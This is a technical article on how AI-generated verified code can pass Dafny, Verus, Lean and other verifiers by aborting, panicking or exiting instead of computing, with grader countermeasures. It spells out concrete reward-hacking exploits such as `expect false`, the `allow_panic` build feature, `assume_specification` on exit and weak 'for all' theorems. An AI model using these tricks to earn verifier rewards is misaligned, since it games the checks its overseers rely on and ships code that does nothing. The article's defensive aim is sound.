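# Closing abort-based loopholes when grading AI-generated verified code

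## How a program that aborts can satisfy its specification

Verified code generation is the task of writing a program together with a machine-checkable proof that the program meets a formal specification. For decades people wrote such proofs by hand, which took so much work that only a tiny fraction of software had them. Language models have greatly reduced that work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and found that at least one of the models tested could solve 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications and its own verifier. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models directly against verifiers. This raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out code generation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written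 Dafny programs.

Whoever sets the task writes the specification, which consists mainly of a precondition (which inputs are permitted) and a postcondition (what must hold when the function returns). The specification is frozen, meaning that the submission may not change it. The model writes the function body and the proof annotations, such as loop invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass through a loop. The verifier turns all of this into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. An automatic grader then converts the outcome into a benchmark score or a training reward. Some graders add other conditions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes eight Dafny tasks, in which an agent earns a strict pass only if the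 verifier accepts its work and the agent stays within limits on time and tools.

Proofs are appealing because they cover every input, while tests cover only a sample. But a model that earns reward for passing a verifier may look for easy ways to pass. Ma and colleagues audit every submission for two of them: weakening the specification and inserting an assumption that the solver accepts without proof. The specification may also be too weak from the start. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports an internal audit of components that had passed Dafny's verifier. In about 27% of them, no postcondition referred to any predicate or function of the paired specification, so wrong code could pass.

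Aborting opens a different loophole. A program can pass verification and compute nothing, because it stops before it has to return an answer. This can happen even when the specification is strong, the submission leaves it unchanged, and the verifier's verdict is correct.

### Four ways for a run to end

A function call can return a value, raise an exception that passes a value to a caller that may catch it, halt the whole process so that no caller regains control, or run forever. In *The Why and How of Deductive Program Verification*, Filliâtre (2026) calls these four outcomes normal termination, exceptional termination, abnormal termination and divergence. An abort is any end of a run other than a normal return, including a halt, a process exit, an uncaught exception or a panic, which is Rust's response to an unrecoverable error. An infinite loop is called non-termination rather than an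 abort because the run never ends.

A program is partially correct if every result it returns satisfies the postcondition. It is totally correct if it also returns on every permitted input. A function that aborts on every input is therefore partially correct for any postcondition, because it never returns a result that could violate it.

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), the founding paper of the field, introduced the notation that links a precondition, a program and a postcondition. The postcondition has to hold only "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a program that aborts can still satisfy its specification. Hoare counted two kinds of failure to terminate: infinite loops, and exceeding a machine limit such as the range of numbers or the size of storage. Apart from proofs that a program avoids infinite loops, Hoare thought it probably better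 to prove the conditional statement and rely on the implementation to give a warning when it had to abandon a run. That is reasonable advice for a person who wants the answer and will see the warning, but a grader that reads only the verifier's verdict never runs the program and so gets no warning.

*Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) gives the standard definition of total correctness, which requires every run from a permitted state to terminate in a state that satisfies the postcondition. Partial correctness requires the postcondition only for runs that terminate. In a small textbook language, where a run either finishes or loops forever, terminating and returning are the same thing. Adding a halt statement makes "terminates" ambiguous, because a program that halts at once does not run forever but does not return either.

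Filliâtre deals with this by defining partial correctness to exclude run-time errors, so that partial correctness plus termination gives total correctness. This does not hold under the looser definition above, because a program that aborts immediately is partially correct and has no infinite loop, but is not totally correct.

### The weakest-precondition rules

Many verifiers, including Filliâtre's Why3, work by computing weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a statement, for a given postcondition, is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees the postcondition afterwards. The verifier starts at the end of the function body and works backwards to the beginning. The body verifies if the specification's precondition implies the resulting condition.

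Exceptions need a second postcondition. Let Q be the normal postcondition, a condition on the returned value, and let R be the exceptional postcondition, a condition that must hold when the function ends by raising an exception. Sekerinski and Zhang (2013), in *On a New Notion of Partial Refinement*, use a calculus of this kind, and Filliâtre teaches one too. Writing wp(S) for the weakest precondition of S with respect to Q and R, the rules that matter for aborts are these:

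| Statement | Partial correctness | Total correctness |
|---|---|---|
| return e | Q(e) | Q(e) |
| raise x | R(x) | R(x) |
| halt | true | false |
| check b at run time, then S | b implies wp(S) | b and wp(S) |

The rule for "raise" does not mention the normal postcondition Q. If the exceptional postcondition R is true of every exception, a function can satisfy its contract by raising one on the first line. If R is always false, the verifier has to prove that no run reaches the "raise", as strict total correctness requires. Useful contracts often lie in between, as in Filliâtre's binary search, which may raise "not found" only when the value is absent from the array.

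The rules for "halt" follow from the two definitions. Partial correctness constrains only runs that return, and a halted run doesn't return, so "halt" satisfies any postcondition from every starting state. Total correctness also requires the run to return, so no starting state is acceptable.

The last row of the table follows from the row above it. A run-time check of b followed by S is shorthand for "if b then S, else halt". The weakest precondition of this conditional requires both "b implies wp(S)" and "not-b implies wp(halt)". Under partial correctness, wp(halt) is true, so the second condition always holds and only "b implies wp(S)" remains. Under total correctness, wp(halt) is false, so the second condition reduces to b and the whole becomes "b and wp(S)". The program's author therefore has to prove b under total correctness, but can assume it in everything after the check under partial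 correctness.

Verification theory has a statement for each of the two forms. EPFL's *assert and error conditions* gives "assume F" the implication and "assert F" the conjunction. In Sekerinski and Zhang's account, assuming false gives "magic", a statement that guarantees every postcondition by not executing, while asserting false gives a statement that guarantees nothing. Under partial correctness, halting therefore follows the same rule as magic, even though any computer can halt and none can execute magic.

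### A worked example: the integer square root

Suppose the task is to compute the integer square root of a natural number n. The frozen specification requires a natural number r such that r\*r <= n < (r+1)\*(r+1). For n = 10 the only such number is 3, because 9 <= 10 < 16. Every n has exactly one integer square root, so this postcondition leaves no room for a wrong answer. An honest solution in Dafny, where the keyword `ensures` introduces the postcondition, looks like this:

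```dafny
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := 0;
  while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n
    invariant r * r <= n
    decreases n - r * r
  {
    r := r + 1;
  }
}
```

The left half of the postcondition follows from the loop invariant, and the right half follows because the loop stops only when its condition is false. The `decreases` line names a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero, so the verifier can prove that the loop ends.

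Now take a body that consists of `return 0;` alone. By the rule for "return", it needs 0 <= n < 1, which is to say n = 0. The specification permits every natural number, so the verifier rejects it. One more statement changes the outcome:

```dafny
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  expect false;
  return 0;
}
```

This version verifies. According to the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual*, the verifier assumes that an `expect` statement's condition is true, and the compiler adds a run-time check of it to the executable. If the check fails, the program halts immediately and prints a message. So `expect b` follows the partial-correctness rule for a run-time check. Working backwards, `return 0` still requires n = 0, and the `expect` statement turns this into "false implies n = 0", which holds for every n. Any other return value, such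 as 17, would also verify. The compiled program halts at the `expect` statement on every input.

Under the total-correctness rule, the same body would need "false and n = 0" to hold. No input satisfies that condition, so the verifier would reject the program.

The trick does not depend on the word `false`. Consider a body that guesses and then checks its guess:

```dafny
  r := n / 2;
  expect r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1);
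```

The condition that comes out at the top has the form "X implies X", so this verifies as well. The program returns the right answer for 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but aborts on 1 and on every number from 6 upwards. A search for the text `expect false` would find nothing, and a short list of small test inputs might miss the problem. Because the compiler has to produce code for the check, the condition cannot mention ghost values, which exist only for the proof. A postcondition that relies on ghost values therefore cannot be copied into an `expect`, although the constant `false` can always be used instead.

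Under the reward formula of Ma and colleagues, a submission scores between 0 and 1 for the weighted share of proof obligations it discharges, plus 2 if it verifies completely, minus penalties if the audit finds something wrong. Every remaining obligation is provable after `expect false`, so the empty square root would score the full 3 points unless the audit detected the statement, while an honest attempt with an unfinished proof would score at most 1.

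### Why "assume false" is a different problem

Dafny also has an `assume` statement. The verifier treats `assume false` the same way as `expect false`, but the compiled programs differ. An `assume` leaves no runtime check, so a program that contains `assume false; return 0;` would return 0 for n = 10. That result violates the postcondition, so the verifier's verdict is wrong. With `expect false`, the program aborts before it can return. The verdict is then correct as a statement of partial correctness, which only requires that any run that returns gives the integer square root.

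An `expect` may be harder to detect than an `assume`. According to the dafny-lang community, Dafny emits a warning for each `assume`, which an author can silence only by marking the statement as an axiom. They describe no such warning for `expect`. People who build graders also know about `assume`. Bursuc and colleagues list `assume(false)` first among their cheating patterns, and Ma and colleagues look for unchecked assumptions in their audit. But an `expect` is checked at run time, so a filter that looks only for unchecked assumptions could miss it.

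### Why the termination check does not help

Dafny normally requires a proof of termination, which rules out endless loops but not aborts. Filliâtre points out that under partial correctness, an endless loop that does nothing satisfies even the postcondition "false". Dafny rejects such a loop by default because no quantity decreases from one pass to the next.

However, as *Statements*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, explains, Dafny proves termination in two places only, loops and recursive calls. The body `expect false; return 0;` contains neither, so there is nothing to check. Nor is the check making a mistake. It rules out runs that go on forever, and a program that halts on its first line has no such runs. (An author can also switch the check off for a loop by writing `decreases *`, which the same chapter describes as sound only with respect to partial correctness.)

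Dafny does rule out some other kinds of failure. Ma and colleagues list array bounds and null dereferences among the things that must be proved safe, so a program cannot avoid meeting its specification by reading past the end of an array. In the table, a bad array access falls under "and", while a failed `expect` falls under "implies". Dafny's verdict is therefore stronger than partial correctness and weaker than total correctness, and how much weaker depends on which statements the submission contains.

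### What the statement is for

The `expect` statement exists for good reasons. The dafny-lang community give four uses:

- **Wrapping external code.** Dafny cannot verify a function written in another language, so a wrapper calls it and uses `expect` to check the result at run time.
- **Run-time tests.** A test method can call the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the tester expects.
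- **Debugging.** When an assertion does not prove, a programmer can run the program with the matching `expect` and look for inputs on which the condition fails.
- **Testing the compiler.** If the verifier has proved a condition and the compiled check of it fails, the compiler has a bug.

For debugging and compiler tests, the manual pairs an `assert` with an `expect` of the same condition and warns that the `assert` must come first. If the `expect` came first, the verifier would assume the condition and then prove the `assert` trivially.

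The wrapper example in the manual contains a small, unintentional version of the loophole. An external function Random takes a natural number n and should return a natural number below n. The wrapper calls Random and then executes `expect r < n` on the result r. For n = 0 the contract is impossible to meet because no natural number is below 0, yet the wrapper verifies because execution halts at the `expect` whenever Random returns a natural number. The manual notes that n has to be positive and recommends adding this as a precondition.

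Dafny has a second form, `:- expect`, for functions that can report failure through their return value. It calls the function and halts the program if the function reports a failure. The verifier again assumes that the call succeeded.

Sekerinski and Zhang offer a more general defence of aborting. Real implementations run out of memory, overflow, or lack features that nobody has written yet, and Microsoft's documentation for .NET recommended raising an exception in unwritten functions. Their notion of partial refinement therefore allows an implementation to end with an exception as long as it leaves the initial state unchanged. They intend the implementation to try to meet its specification and fail safely if it cannot, but the definition cannot require it to try. A body that consists of a single "raise" changes nothing, so it is a partial refinement of any specification. This is harmless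 among programmers who want the software to work, but not when a reward depends on the verdict alone.

A grader can use several countermeasures, alone or together. In Rust and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the problem takes the form of panics, and a grader can require a proof that no permitted input causes one. Total-correctness modes treat an exception or a missing result as a failed proof. Contracts can restrict the exceptions a function may raise, and a must-return specification names the inputs for which the program must return a successful result. A grader can also ban `expect`, exit calls and similar constructs from submissions, or rewrite them into something the verifier has to prove. Differential execution runs the verified program on concrete inputs and compares its behaviour with that of a reference program or an executable specification.

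## Proving that Rust code cannot panic

Dafny's verifier assumes that the condition of an `expect` statement holds, but verifiers for Rust mostly require the author to prove that each operation that might panic won't. This requirement is the "b and wp(S)" rule from the total-correctness column above. A function is panic-free once its author has proved this for every such operation.

Many Rust operations can panic. Some code panics on purpose, through the macros `panic!`, `unreachable!` and `assert!`. The methods `unwrap` and `expect` take the value out of an `Option` (a value or nothing) or a `Result` (a value or an error), and panic if there is no value. Rust's `expect` method is unrelated to Dafny's `expect` statement. Indexing panics when the index is outside the array, and division panics when the divisor is zero. In a debug build, arithmetic also panics when the result does not fit its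 integer type.

### The square root task with machine integers

Overflow is the item on this list that most easily catches honest programs. The Dafny solution to the integer square root task used natural numbers of unlimited size. A direct translation into Verus, with 32-bit integers, looks like this:

```rust
fn isqrt(n: u32) -> (r: u32)
    ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1),
{
    let mut k: u32 = 0;
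    while (k + 1) * (k + 1) <= n
        invariant k * k <= n,
        decreases n - k * k,
    {
        k = k + 1;
    }
    k
}
```

The postcondition keeps its exact meaning because Verus uses unlimited mathematical integers in specifications. But the loop condition is executable code, where a `u32` cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. When k reaches 65,535, the largest possible answer, the loop condition computes 65,536 × 65,536, which is 4,294,967,296 and exceeds that limit by one. This happens for every n from 4,294,836,225 upwards, about one input in 33,000, so a handful of random tests would probably miss it.

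A debug build panics on these inputs. In a release build, the product normally wraps to 0 and the loop continues past the right answer. For the largest n, the loop never stops because no `u32` exceeds n. Verus requires a proof that executable arithmetic cannot overflow, so it rejects the program with the message "possible arithmetic underflow/overflow".

One repair is to compute the product in 64 bits, but the proof then needs the bound k <= 65,535. If k could be any `u32`, k + 1 could be 2^32 and its square 2^64, which is again one more than the type can hold. The bound follows from the invariant k\*k <= n, but deriving it means reasoning about products of variables, so the author may have to state it separately and help the solver prove it. Another repair replaces the condition with `k + 1 <= n / (k + 1)`, which is equivalent for whole numbers and avoids the multiplication, but the verifier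 must then prove that the divisor is not zero and that k + 1 does not overflow.

### What Verus requires before a panic

When verified code calls a function, Verus looks only at the called function's contract. The standard library can therefore control panics through preconditions. The source of that library, Verus' *vstd* (2025), contains three relevant functions, with contracts that amount to this:

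```rust
__call_panic(message) -> !    requires allow_panic()
unreached<A>() -> A           requires false
runtime_assert(b: bool)       requires b
```

`vpanic!`, the library's substitute for Rust's `panic!`, calls the function `__call_panic`. That function's precondition is `allow_panic()`, a constant that is true if the library is built with the optional feature of the same name and false otherwise.

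Suppose a submission answers the square root task with a body that contains only `vpanic!()`. Verus rejects it when the feature is off, because the submission would have to prove "false" for every n. With the feature on, the precondition is true, so the same body verifies. This one build setting therefore changes the rule for a panic from total correctness to partial correctness.

The default configuration of Verus' *vstd* (2026) is the safe one. The June 14, 2026 release has five features, and only `std` and `alloc` are on by default. But features are part of the build configuration, so freezing the specification does not freeze them. A grader also has to pin the features by supplying the build files itself and ignoring any in the submission.

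The function `unreached` marks branches that the author believes are impossible, such as the last arm of a case distinction that already covers everything. Verus accepts the call only if it can prove that no execution can reach it. The function `runtime_assert` compiles to a real check, but only after the author has proved that the check will succeed. The guess-and-check trick from the Dafny example would therefore require a proof that the guess is right for every n.

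The other sources of panics get preconditions or built-in checks of the same kind:

| Operation | When it panics | What Verus needs a proof of |
|---|---|---|
| `vpanic!()` | always | `allow_panic()`, false by default |
| `unreached()` | always | false |
| `runtime_assert(b)` | b is false | b |
| `x.unwrap()`, `x.expect(...)` | x holds no value | x holds a value |
| `v[i]` | i is out of range | i is in range |
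| `x / y` | y is 0 | y is not 0 |
| `x + y`, `x * y` | the result does not fit | the result fits |

For example, in the library's April 2026 release, Verus gives `unwrap` on a `Result` the precondition that the `Result` is `Ok`, meaning it holds a value.

### Process exits and functions without a contract

Rust programs can also stop without panicking by calling the standard function `std::process::exit`, which ends the whole process and never returns to its caller. Banning `unsafe` code does not exclude it. Rust's *Function exit* explains that the language could not make `exit` unsafe, because returning from `main` also calls it. The same page gives an example in which a program exits with code 256 but Linux reports 0, which usually means success.

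As of April 2026, Verus's contracts for Rust's standard library cover vectors, options, results, numbers and much else, but not `std::process`, the module that contains `exit`. Verus rejects calls to library functions that have no contract. In an exercise described below, it rejected a harmless bit-counting function as "not supported" because the library lacked a contract for some integer sizes. A direct call to `exit` from verified code should fail too.

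Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains that the `assume_specification` directive attaches a contract to an existing function, and that Verus accepts this contract without proof. A submission could use the directive to supply the missing contract for `exit`, with no precondition, and could then call `exit` again without proving the call unreachable. The same page notes that Verus does not allow two specifications for one function. The grader could therefore declare `exit` itself, with the precondition "false", in a file that the submission cannot change. Any call would then need a proof that it is unreachable, and a second, weaker declaration would cause an error. The grader would also have to forbid wrappers whose bodies Verus trusts, because a submission could hide the call inside one.

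### The unwinding signature

When a Rust program panics, it usually unwinds, meaning that it exits one function call after another, cleaning up as it goes, until a caller catches the panic or the thread ends. In Verus, a function's signature can specify whether the function may unwind. Verus' *Unwinding signature* describes three forms. A function with no annotation may unwind, one marked `no_unwind` may not, and one marked `no_unwind when c` may not unwind on inputs that satisfy the condition `c`.

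The guide illustrates the conditional form with a function that looks up an element by its index. With the names changed, its signature is:

```rust
fn element(&self, pos: usize) -> (out: T)
    ensures pos < self.len() && out == self[pos]
    no_unwind when pos < self.len()
```

Suppose a container has three elements, at positions 0, 1 and 2. For position 1, the last line forbids unwinding, so if the call either returns or unwinds, it must return the element. For position 7, unwinding is allowed, and the call cannot return normally because the postcondition would then require 7 < 3. The guide concludes that the function must unwind there, which is true as long as the call neither runs forever nor ends the process.

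Without its last line, the same contract would also accept a function that panics for every position.

According to the guide, Verus rules out common causes of panics, such as overflow, even in functions whose signature allows unwinding, which is the default. A call to trusted code can still panic. Suppose the task comes with a trusted helper that panics when a key is missing, and its contract has a postcondition but no precondition. A submission could call the helper with a missing key. Verus would assume the helper's postcondition after the call, but the compiled program would panic inside the helper, and the submission would never return a value for its own postcondition to apply to. If the frozen signature says `no_unwind`, Verus has to reject the call, because nothing in the helper's contract rules out unwinding.

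Adding `no_unwind` to every frozen signature can force honest authors to rewrite correct code. In the April 2026 library, Verus marks the function that swaps two values as `no_unwind`, but not the contract for `unwrap` on a `Result`. If the annotation is applied strictly, a function marked `no_unwind` cannot call `unwrap`, even if its author has proved that the value is there. The author would have to replace the call with code that handles both cases. The annotation also does not prevent every early termination, since `exit` ends the process without unwinding.

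Verus also uses `no_unwind` to protect invariants on shared data, which explains why the annotation is about unwinding and not about aborts in general. Verified code may temporarily break such an invariant, provided it restores it before other code can access the data. If a panic interrupted the code before then and another part of the program caught the panic, that part would find the data in a broken state. Verus therefore forbids unwinding while the invariant may be broken, and requires `no_unwind` on the clean-up code that runs when a value goes out of use.

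### What other Rust verifiers check by default

Most other verifiers for Rust also check for panics, but they differ on termination, and that decides what a dishonest submission can try next.

Prusti reports an error unless it can prove that a panic is unreachable. Prusti's *Absence of panics* page gives the example of a program consisting of a single `unreachable!()`, which Prusti rejects because the statement "might be reachable". According to the same page, users can disable the overflow checks, and a program may verify even if some or all of its runs never end.

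Creusot translates Rust into the language of the Why3 platform, and its developers say it verifies that code is safe from panics, overflows and assertion failures. It doesn't require termination by default. In an example from its guide, a function specified to return 42 verifies even though its body is an endless loop. The `terminates` attribute rules this out, but in the 2024 edition of the guide, functions with this attribute could not contain loops, so an honest square root function would have had to use recursion. An older Creusot readme also mentions a flag, `--unbounded`, that turns off the bounds on integers.

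So in Prusti and in Creusot, a submission that can no longer panic can loop forever instead.

Kani is a model checker from Amazon Web Services. The user writes a harness, a small function that resembles a unit test but calls the code with arbitrary inputs, and Kani searches for an input that fails a check. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe its guarantee in *Kani* as "partial correctness with panic safety". Kani turns every possible panic into an assertion, so a successful run shows that no permitted input causes a panic and that every returned result satisfies the postcondition.

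Whether Kani also shows termination depends on how it treats loops. In its basic mode, it unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of passes and reports a failure if more passes are possible, so success also means that the loops end. If the user supplies a loop invariant instead, Kani reasons about one arbitrary pass and rules out endless loops only if the user also adds a `loop_decreases` clause. It prints a warning if that clause is missing. Kani does not check that recursive functions terminate. The grader also has to supply the harness, because a harness that contains `kani::assume(false)` passes for any code.

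The tool hax translates Rust into the languages of several proof systems, and its defaults depend on which one the user picks. *Panic freedom*, by Cryspen, the company behind hax, gives the example of a function that squares an 8-bit integer. Squaring 16 gives 256, one more than the type can hold. When hax translates the function into F\*, a language with a built-in verifier, the proof fails even if the user adds no annotations, because F\* cannot show that the product fits. By default, F\* also requires each loop to have a quantity that decreases with each iteration.

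The same function passes when the target is Lean. In the Lean edition of Cryspen's *Panic freedom*, a panic is one possible outcome of the translated function, so the translation type-checks as it stands. The programmer has to prove panic freedom only after adding a postcondition, though even the postcondition "true" is enough to require the proof. Lean also accepts `sorry` in place of a proof, and the build then succeeds with a warning. A grader that checks only whether the build succeeded would therefore accept a function with no contract, or one with a contract but no proof.

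| Tool | Panics, by default | Termination, by default | What weakens the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | proof required | checks loops and recursion | the `allow_panic` feature |
| Prusti | proof required | no check | disabling overflow checks |
| Creusot | proof required | only with `terminates` | `--unbounded` in older versions |
| Kani | proof required | by unrolling, or with `loop_decreases` | assumptions in the harness |
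| hax with F\* | proof required | proof required | a "lax" run and its cache |

The last entry in the table comes from a warning in Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate*. F\* has a `--lax` option that runs a quick check without the real proofs but still prints that all verification conditions were discharged. In the setup that Cryspen used, a cache stored the outcome, and later removing the option did not invalidate it. A user who did not delete the cache could therefore see a success message for unproved code.

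### Four tools on the same crate

In that exercise, from December 2025, Cryspen tried to prove that a small published Rust package, or crate, that computes greatest common divisors terminates and never panics. Cryspen used hax with F\*, Kani, Verus, and Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean. It did not try to prove that the answers are right. A function that returned 0 for every input would have passed, so panic-freedom complements a postcondition but cannot replace it.

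The crate contains two algorithms. Euclid's algorithm repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is zero. It cannot panic, because the loop divides by b only while b is not zero, and it ends because b shrinks on every pass. All four tools verified it with little help. Hax and Verus needed only one annotation, which named b as the decreasing quantity. Aeneas needed a short theorem about the loop, which also named b.

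At first, Kani never finished because it kept unrolling the loop. Cryspen then limited the inputs to values below 200 and the loop to 15 passes, and the check succeeded. Replacing the loop limit with the loop invariant "true" made the check faster and extended it to all inputs, but the check no longer proved that the loop terminates.

The binary algorithm was much harder. It avoids division by shifting numbers to the right, dropping all the zeros at the end of their binary form. If the number is 0, the count of trailing zeros equals the full width of the type, and shifting by that much panics. The original code never does this, because it handles zero inputs separately and leaves the loop before a zero can reach the shift. Each tool needed help to establish that:

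| Tool | Changes to the Rust code | Further help | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| hax with F\* | rewrote the loop to remove `break` | a declaration of the bit-counting function, five lemmas without proofs | yes |
| Kani | none besides annotations | the invariant v != 0 | no |
| Verus | removed two redundant shifts and two integer sizes | an invariant, two small proofs about bits, one axiom | yes |
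| Aeneas | none | several statements with `sorry` for a proof | yes |

In Verus, Cryspen first inserted four unproved assumptions so that the code would pass verification. A specialised procedure for bit operations proved two of them. The other two were that removing trailing zeros cannot turn a nonzero number into zero, and Cryspen replaced them with an axiom, a statement that Verus accepts without proof. The axiom is true, and so are the lemmas for F\*.

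A grader must forbid unproved assumptions to block `assume false`. Under that rule, the binary algorithm as Cryspen left it would fail in three of the four tools, even though the program never panics. A model would have to prove the missing facts about bit operations, or the grader would have to provide them in its own trusted library. Kani needed no such facts, but it did not prove termination.

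### What panic-freedom costs honest submissions

Some submissions that fail a panic-freedom check contain real bugs. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary code written by language models, found more overflow crashes in Rust than in other languages. Python's integers grow as needed, while C, C++ and Java typically continue with a wrong number after an overflow and report no error. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found the same pattern and warned that overflow errors may stay hidden in languages without overflow checks. A verifier is right to reject these Rust programs, and the rejections provide little evidence about how much the check burdens correct code.

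Requiring proof that code cannot panic adds proof work even when the code is correct. *VeriContest* (2026) measured how models fail at writing Verus programs for competition problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to write the specification, code and proof together, 57.5% of its errors were verification failures. This category includes arithmetic overflow and six other causes, such as unproved postconditions and loop invariants, so overflow obligations accounted for at most 57.5% of the errors.

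Kani can need a lot of computing time to prove that code cannot panic. Delmas and colleagues tried to check Euclid's algorithm for all pairs of 64-bit numbers by unrolling the loop up to 94 times, and Kani had not finished after an hour. With a contract and a loop invariant, it finished in 0.54 seconds. But the solver could not handle the natural postcondition, that the result divides both inputs, so they settled for "the result is positive". A function that always returns 1 satisfies that postcondition and never panics. A grader that simplifies its postconditions to make panic checks practical may therefore accept wrong answers.

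They also report on Hifitime, a library for date and time calculations. Of 158 automatically generated harnesses, 57 exceeded a 60-second time limit, mostly because Kani re-analysed the same loop in every function that used it. A grader with a strict time limit would have to decide how to handle such cases, since a timeout doesn't show whether the code can panic.

Proof attempts have also found panics that testing missed. The first 11 harnesses for Hifitime checked only for panics and similar failures, and they uncovered eight categories of bugs that 78 existing tests had not caught. In Cedar, a language for access rules, Kani found a function that could panic by cutting a string in the middle of a multi-byte character. Cedar's developers were already comparing its behaviour with a formal reference model on concrete inputs, but this had not revealed the bug.

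Panic-freedom also requires more from whoever writes the specification. The Verus guide has an example function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight in three doublings. The function verifies only with the precondition that the input lies between -16 and 15. A model cannot add that precondition to a frozen specification. If the grader forgot it, no correct solution exists, because the product of 8 and 100, for example, does not fit in 8 bits. A panicking program would still pass under partial correctness, but every submission fails when panic-freedom is required, which at least reveals that something is wrong with the task.

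Some verification projects consider it too demanding to prove that code cannot panic. *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (Tafese, 2025) notes that ruling out every panic can force users of the model checker SeaBMC to write very strong preconditions. SeaBMC therefore offers a mode in which a panic ends the run without counting as an error. The idea comes from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that panic deliberately to stop incorrect transactions. Using that mode in a grader would fully restore the loophole.

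Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust, makes a narrower exception. Its developers verify parts of it with Verus, whose contract for `unwrap` requires a proof that the value is present. Asterinas' *UnwrapOrPanic* documents an alternative method that panics if the value is missing and lets the verifier assume afterwards that it is present. Dafny's `expect` does the same, but this method also requires the caller either to prove that the value is present or to have permission to panic, through a precondition named `may_panic()`. A grader that lets submissions import third-party libraries would have to look for such methods and make sure that the permission is never available.

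## Proof modes that count an exception or a missing result as failure

Verus stops a submission from panicking by attaching a precondition to each operation that might panic. Some other tools allow the program to fail but make the failure part of the function's result. The frozen specification can then require a successful result, so a program that aborts cannot be proved to meet it.

### Failure as a value in Aeneas

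Aeneas, one of the four tools in Cryspen's exercise, translates a Rust function into a Lean function whose result takes one of three forms:

```lean
inductive Result (α : Type u) where
  | ok (v : α)
  | fail (e : Error)
  | div
```

The result `ok v` means the function returned the value v. The result `fail e` means it panicked, and e records the kind of error, such as an overflow or a failed assertion. The result `div`, for divergence, means it never finishes. If any step of a function fails, the whole function fails, and the remaining steps have no effect on the result. For example, k + 1 gives `ok` if the sum fits its integer type and `fail` if it doesn't.

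For the integer square root of a 32-bit number, a grader could freeze this theorem:

```lean
theorem isqrt_spec (n : U32) :
  ∃ r, isqrt n = ok r ∧
    r.val * r.val ≤ n.val ∧ n.val < (r.val + 1) * (r.val + 1)
```

The general pattern is "there is a y such that f(x) = ok y and Q(y)", where Q is the postcondition. The suffix `.val` converts a machine integer into an ordinary number, so the products in the theorem cannot overflow.

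If the submitted body is just `panic!()`, Aeneas translates it into `fail panic`, and the proof would need an r for which `fail panic = ok r`. No such r exists, because `fail` and `ok` never produce equal values in Lean. An endless loop, which becomes `div`, has no proof either, because `div` differs from every `ok r`. The guess-and-check program, which computes n / 2 and then asserts that the guess is right, gives `ok` for n = 4 but `fail` for n = 1. Since the theorem covers every n, one failing input makes it false. The theorem is also false for the direct translation into 32-bit Rust, which overflows on the largest inputs.

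A theorem can look very similar and give none of this protection:

```lean
theorem isqrt_weak (n : U32) :
  ∀ r, isqrt n = ok r →
    r.val * r.val ≤ n.val ∧ n.val < (r.val + 1) * (r.val + 1)
```

The "for all" version expresses only partial correctness. For the panicking body, `isqrt n = ok r` is false for every r, so the theorem holds trivially. Whoever writes the frozen theorem therefore has to use "there is" instead.

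Requiring that "there is" a result strengthens a specification only if the function's type can represent failure. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) discusses Clever, a benchmark whose specifications require that "there is a result such that the implementation returns it and it meets the specification". Clever's implementations are ordinary Lean functions, which Lean accepts only if they always terminate. Such a function always returns some output, so every submission meets the first half of the requirement. In Aeneas, that half is often the hardest part to prove, because the author has to show that every step succeeds.

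### Lean's two kinds of postcondition

Lean also has its own program logic for imperative code. The programmer writes the code in a monad, a type that fixes which effects the code may have, such as changing state or throwing exceptions. The `mvcgen` tactic breaks the specification into verification conditions, much as Dafny does, and the programmer supplies the loop invariants.

Here is a square root function that gives up immediately. Its type, `Except String Nat`, means that it either returns a natural number or throws an exception carrying a text message:

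```lean
def isqrt (n : Nat) : Except String Nat :=
  throw "unsupported"
```

Lean offers two ways to write the postcondition:

```lean
-- exceptions forbidden
⦃⌜True⌝⦄ isqrt n ⦃⇓ r => ⌜r * r ≤ n ∧ n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)⌝⦄

-- exceptions tolerated
⦃⌜True⌝⦄ isqrt n ⦃⇓? r => ⌜r * r ≤ n ∧ n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)⌝⦄
```

The precondition is on the left, the program in the middle and the postcondition on the right. The symbol `⇓` is short for `PostCond.noThrow`, which sets the exceptional postcondition to false, and `⇓?` is short for `PostCond.mayThrow`, which sets it to true. By the weakest-precondition rule for "raise", the proof obligation for the function above is "false" under `⇓`, so the function fails, but only "true" under `⇓?`, so it passes.

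Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* uses the strict form in its opening example, a loop that sums an array. The choice makes no difference there because the program runs in the monad `Id`, which has no exceptions, but it matters when a task lets the submission use a monad that has them.

Loop invariants in this logic can have an exceptional part too. In the tutorial's example of a loop with an early return, the helper that builds the invariant takes an `onExcept` argument, a condition that must hold if the loop throws. The invariants are part of the submission, so it could set this condition to "true". That would not help under a frozen `⇓`, because the proof must still show that the condition implies the exceptional postcondition, which is "false".

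A missing result can count as a failure in the same way. Lean's `Option` type holds either a value or `none`. Library documentation from Verified zkEVM, a project that verifies software for cryptographic proofs, describes a version of the logic that gives `none` its own postcondition. If the grader sets that postcondition to false, a program that ends in `none` cannot pass verification.

The grader should also supply both the monad and the instance that defines how the logic interprets it. According to Lean's reference manual, this is an instance of the type class `WP`, which library authors provide for their own monads. If a submission could define both, its instance could treat a failed run as satisfying every postcondition. The frozen specification would still contain `⇓`, but the symbol would no longer rule out that failure.

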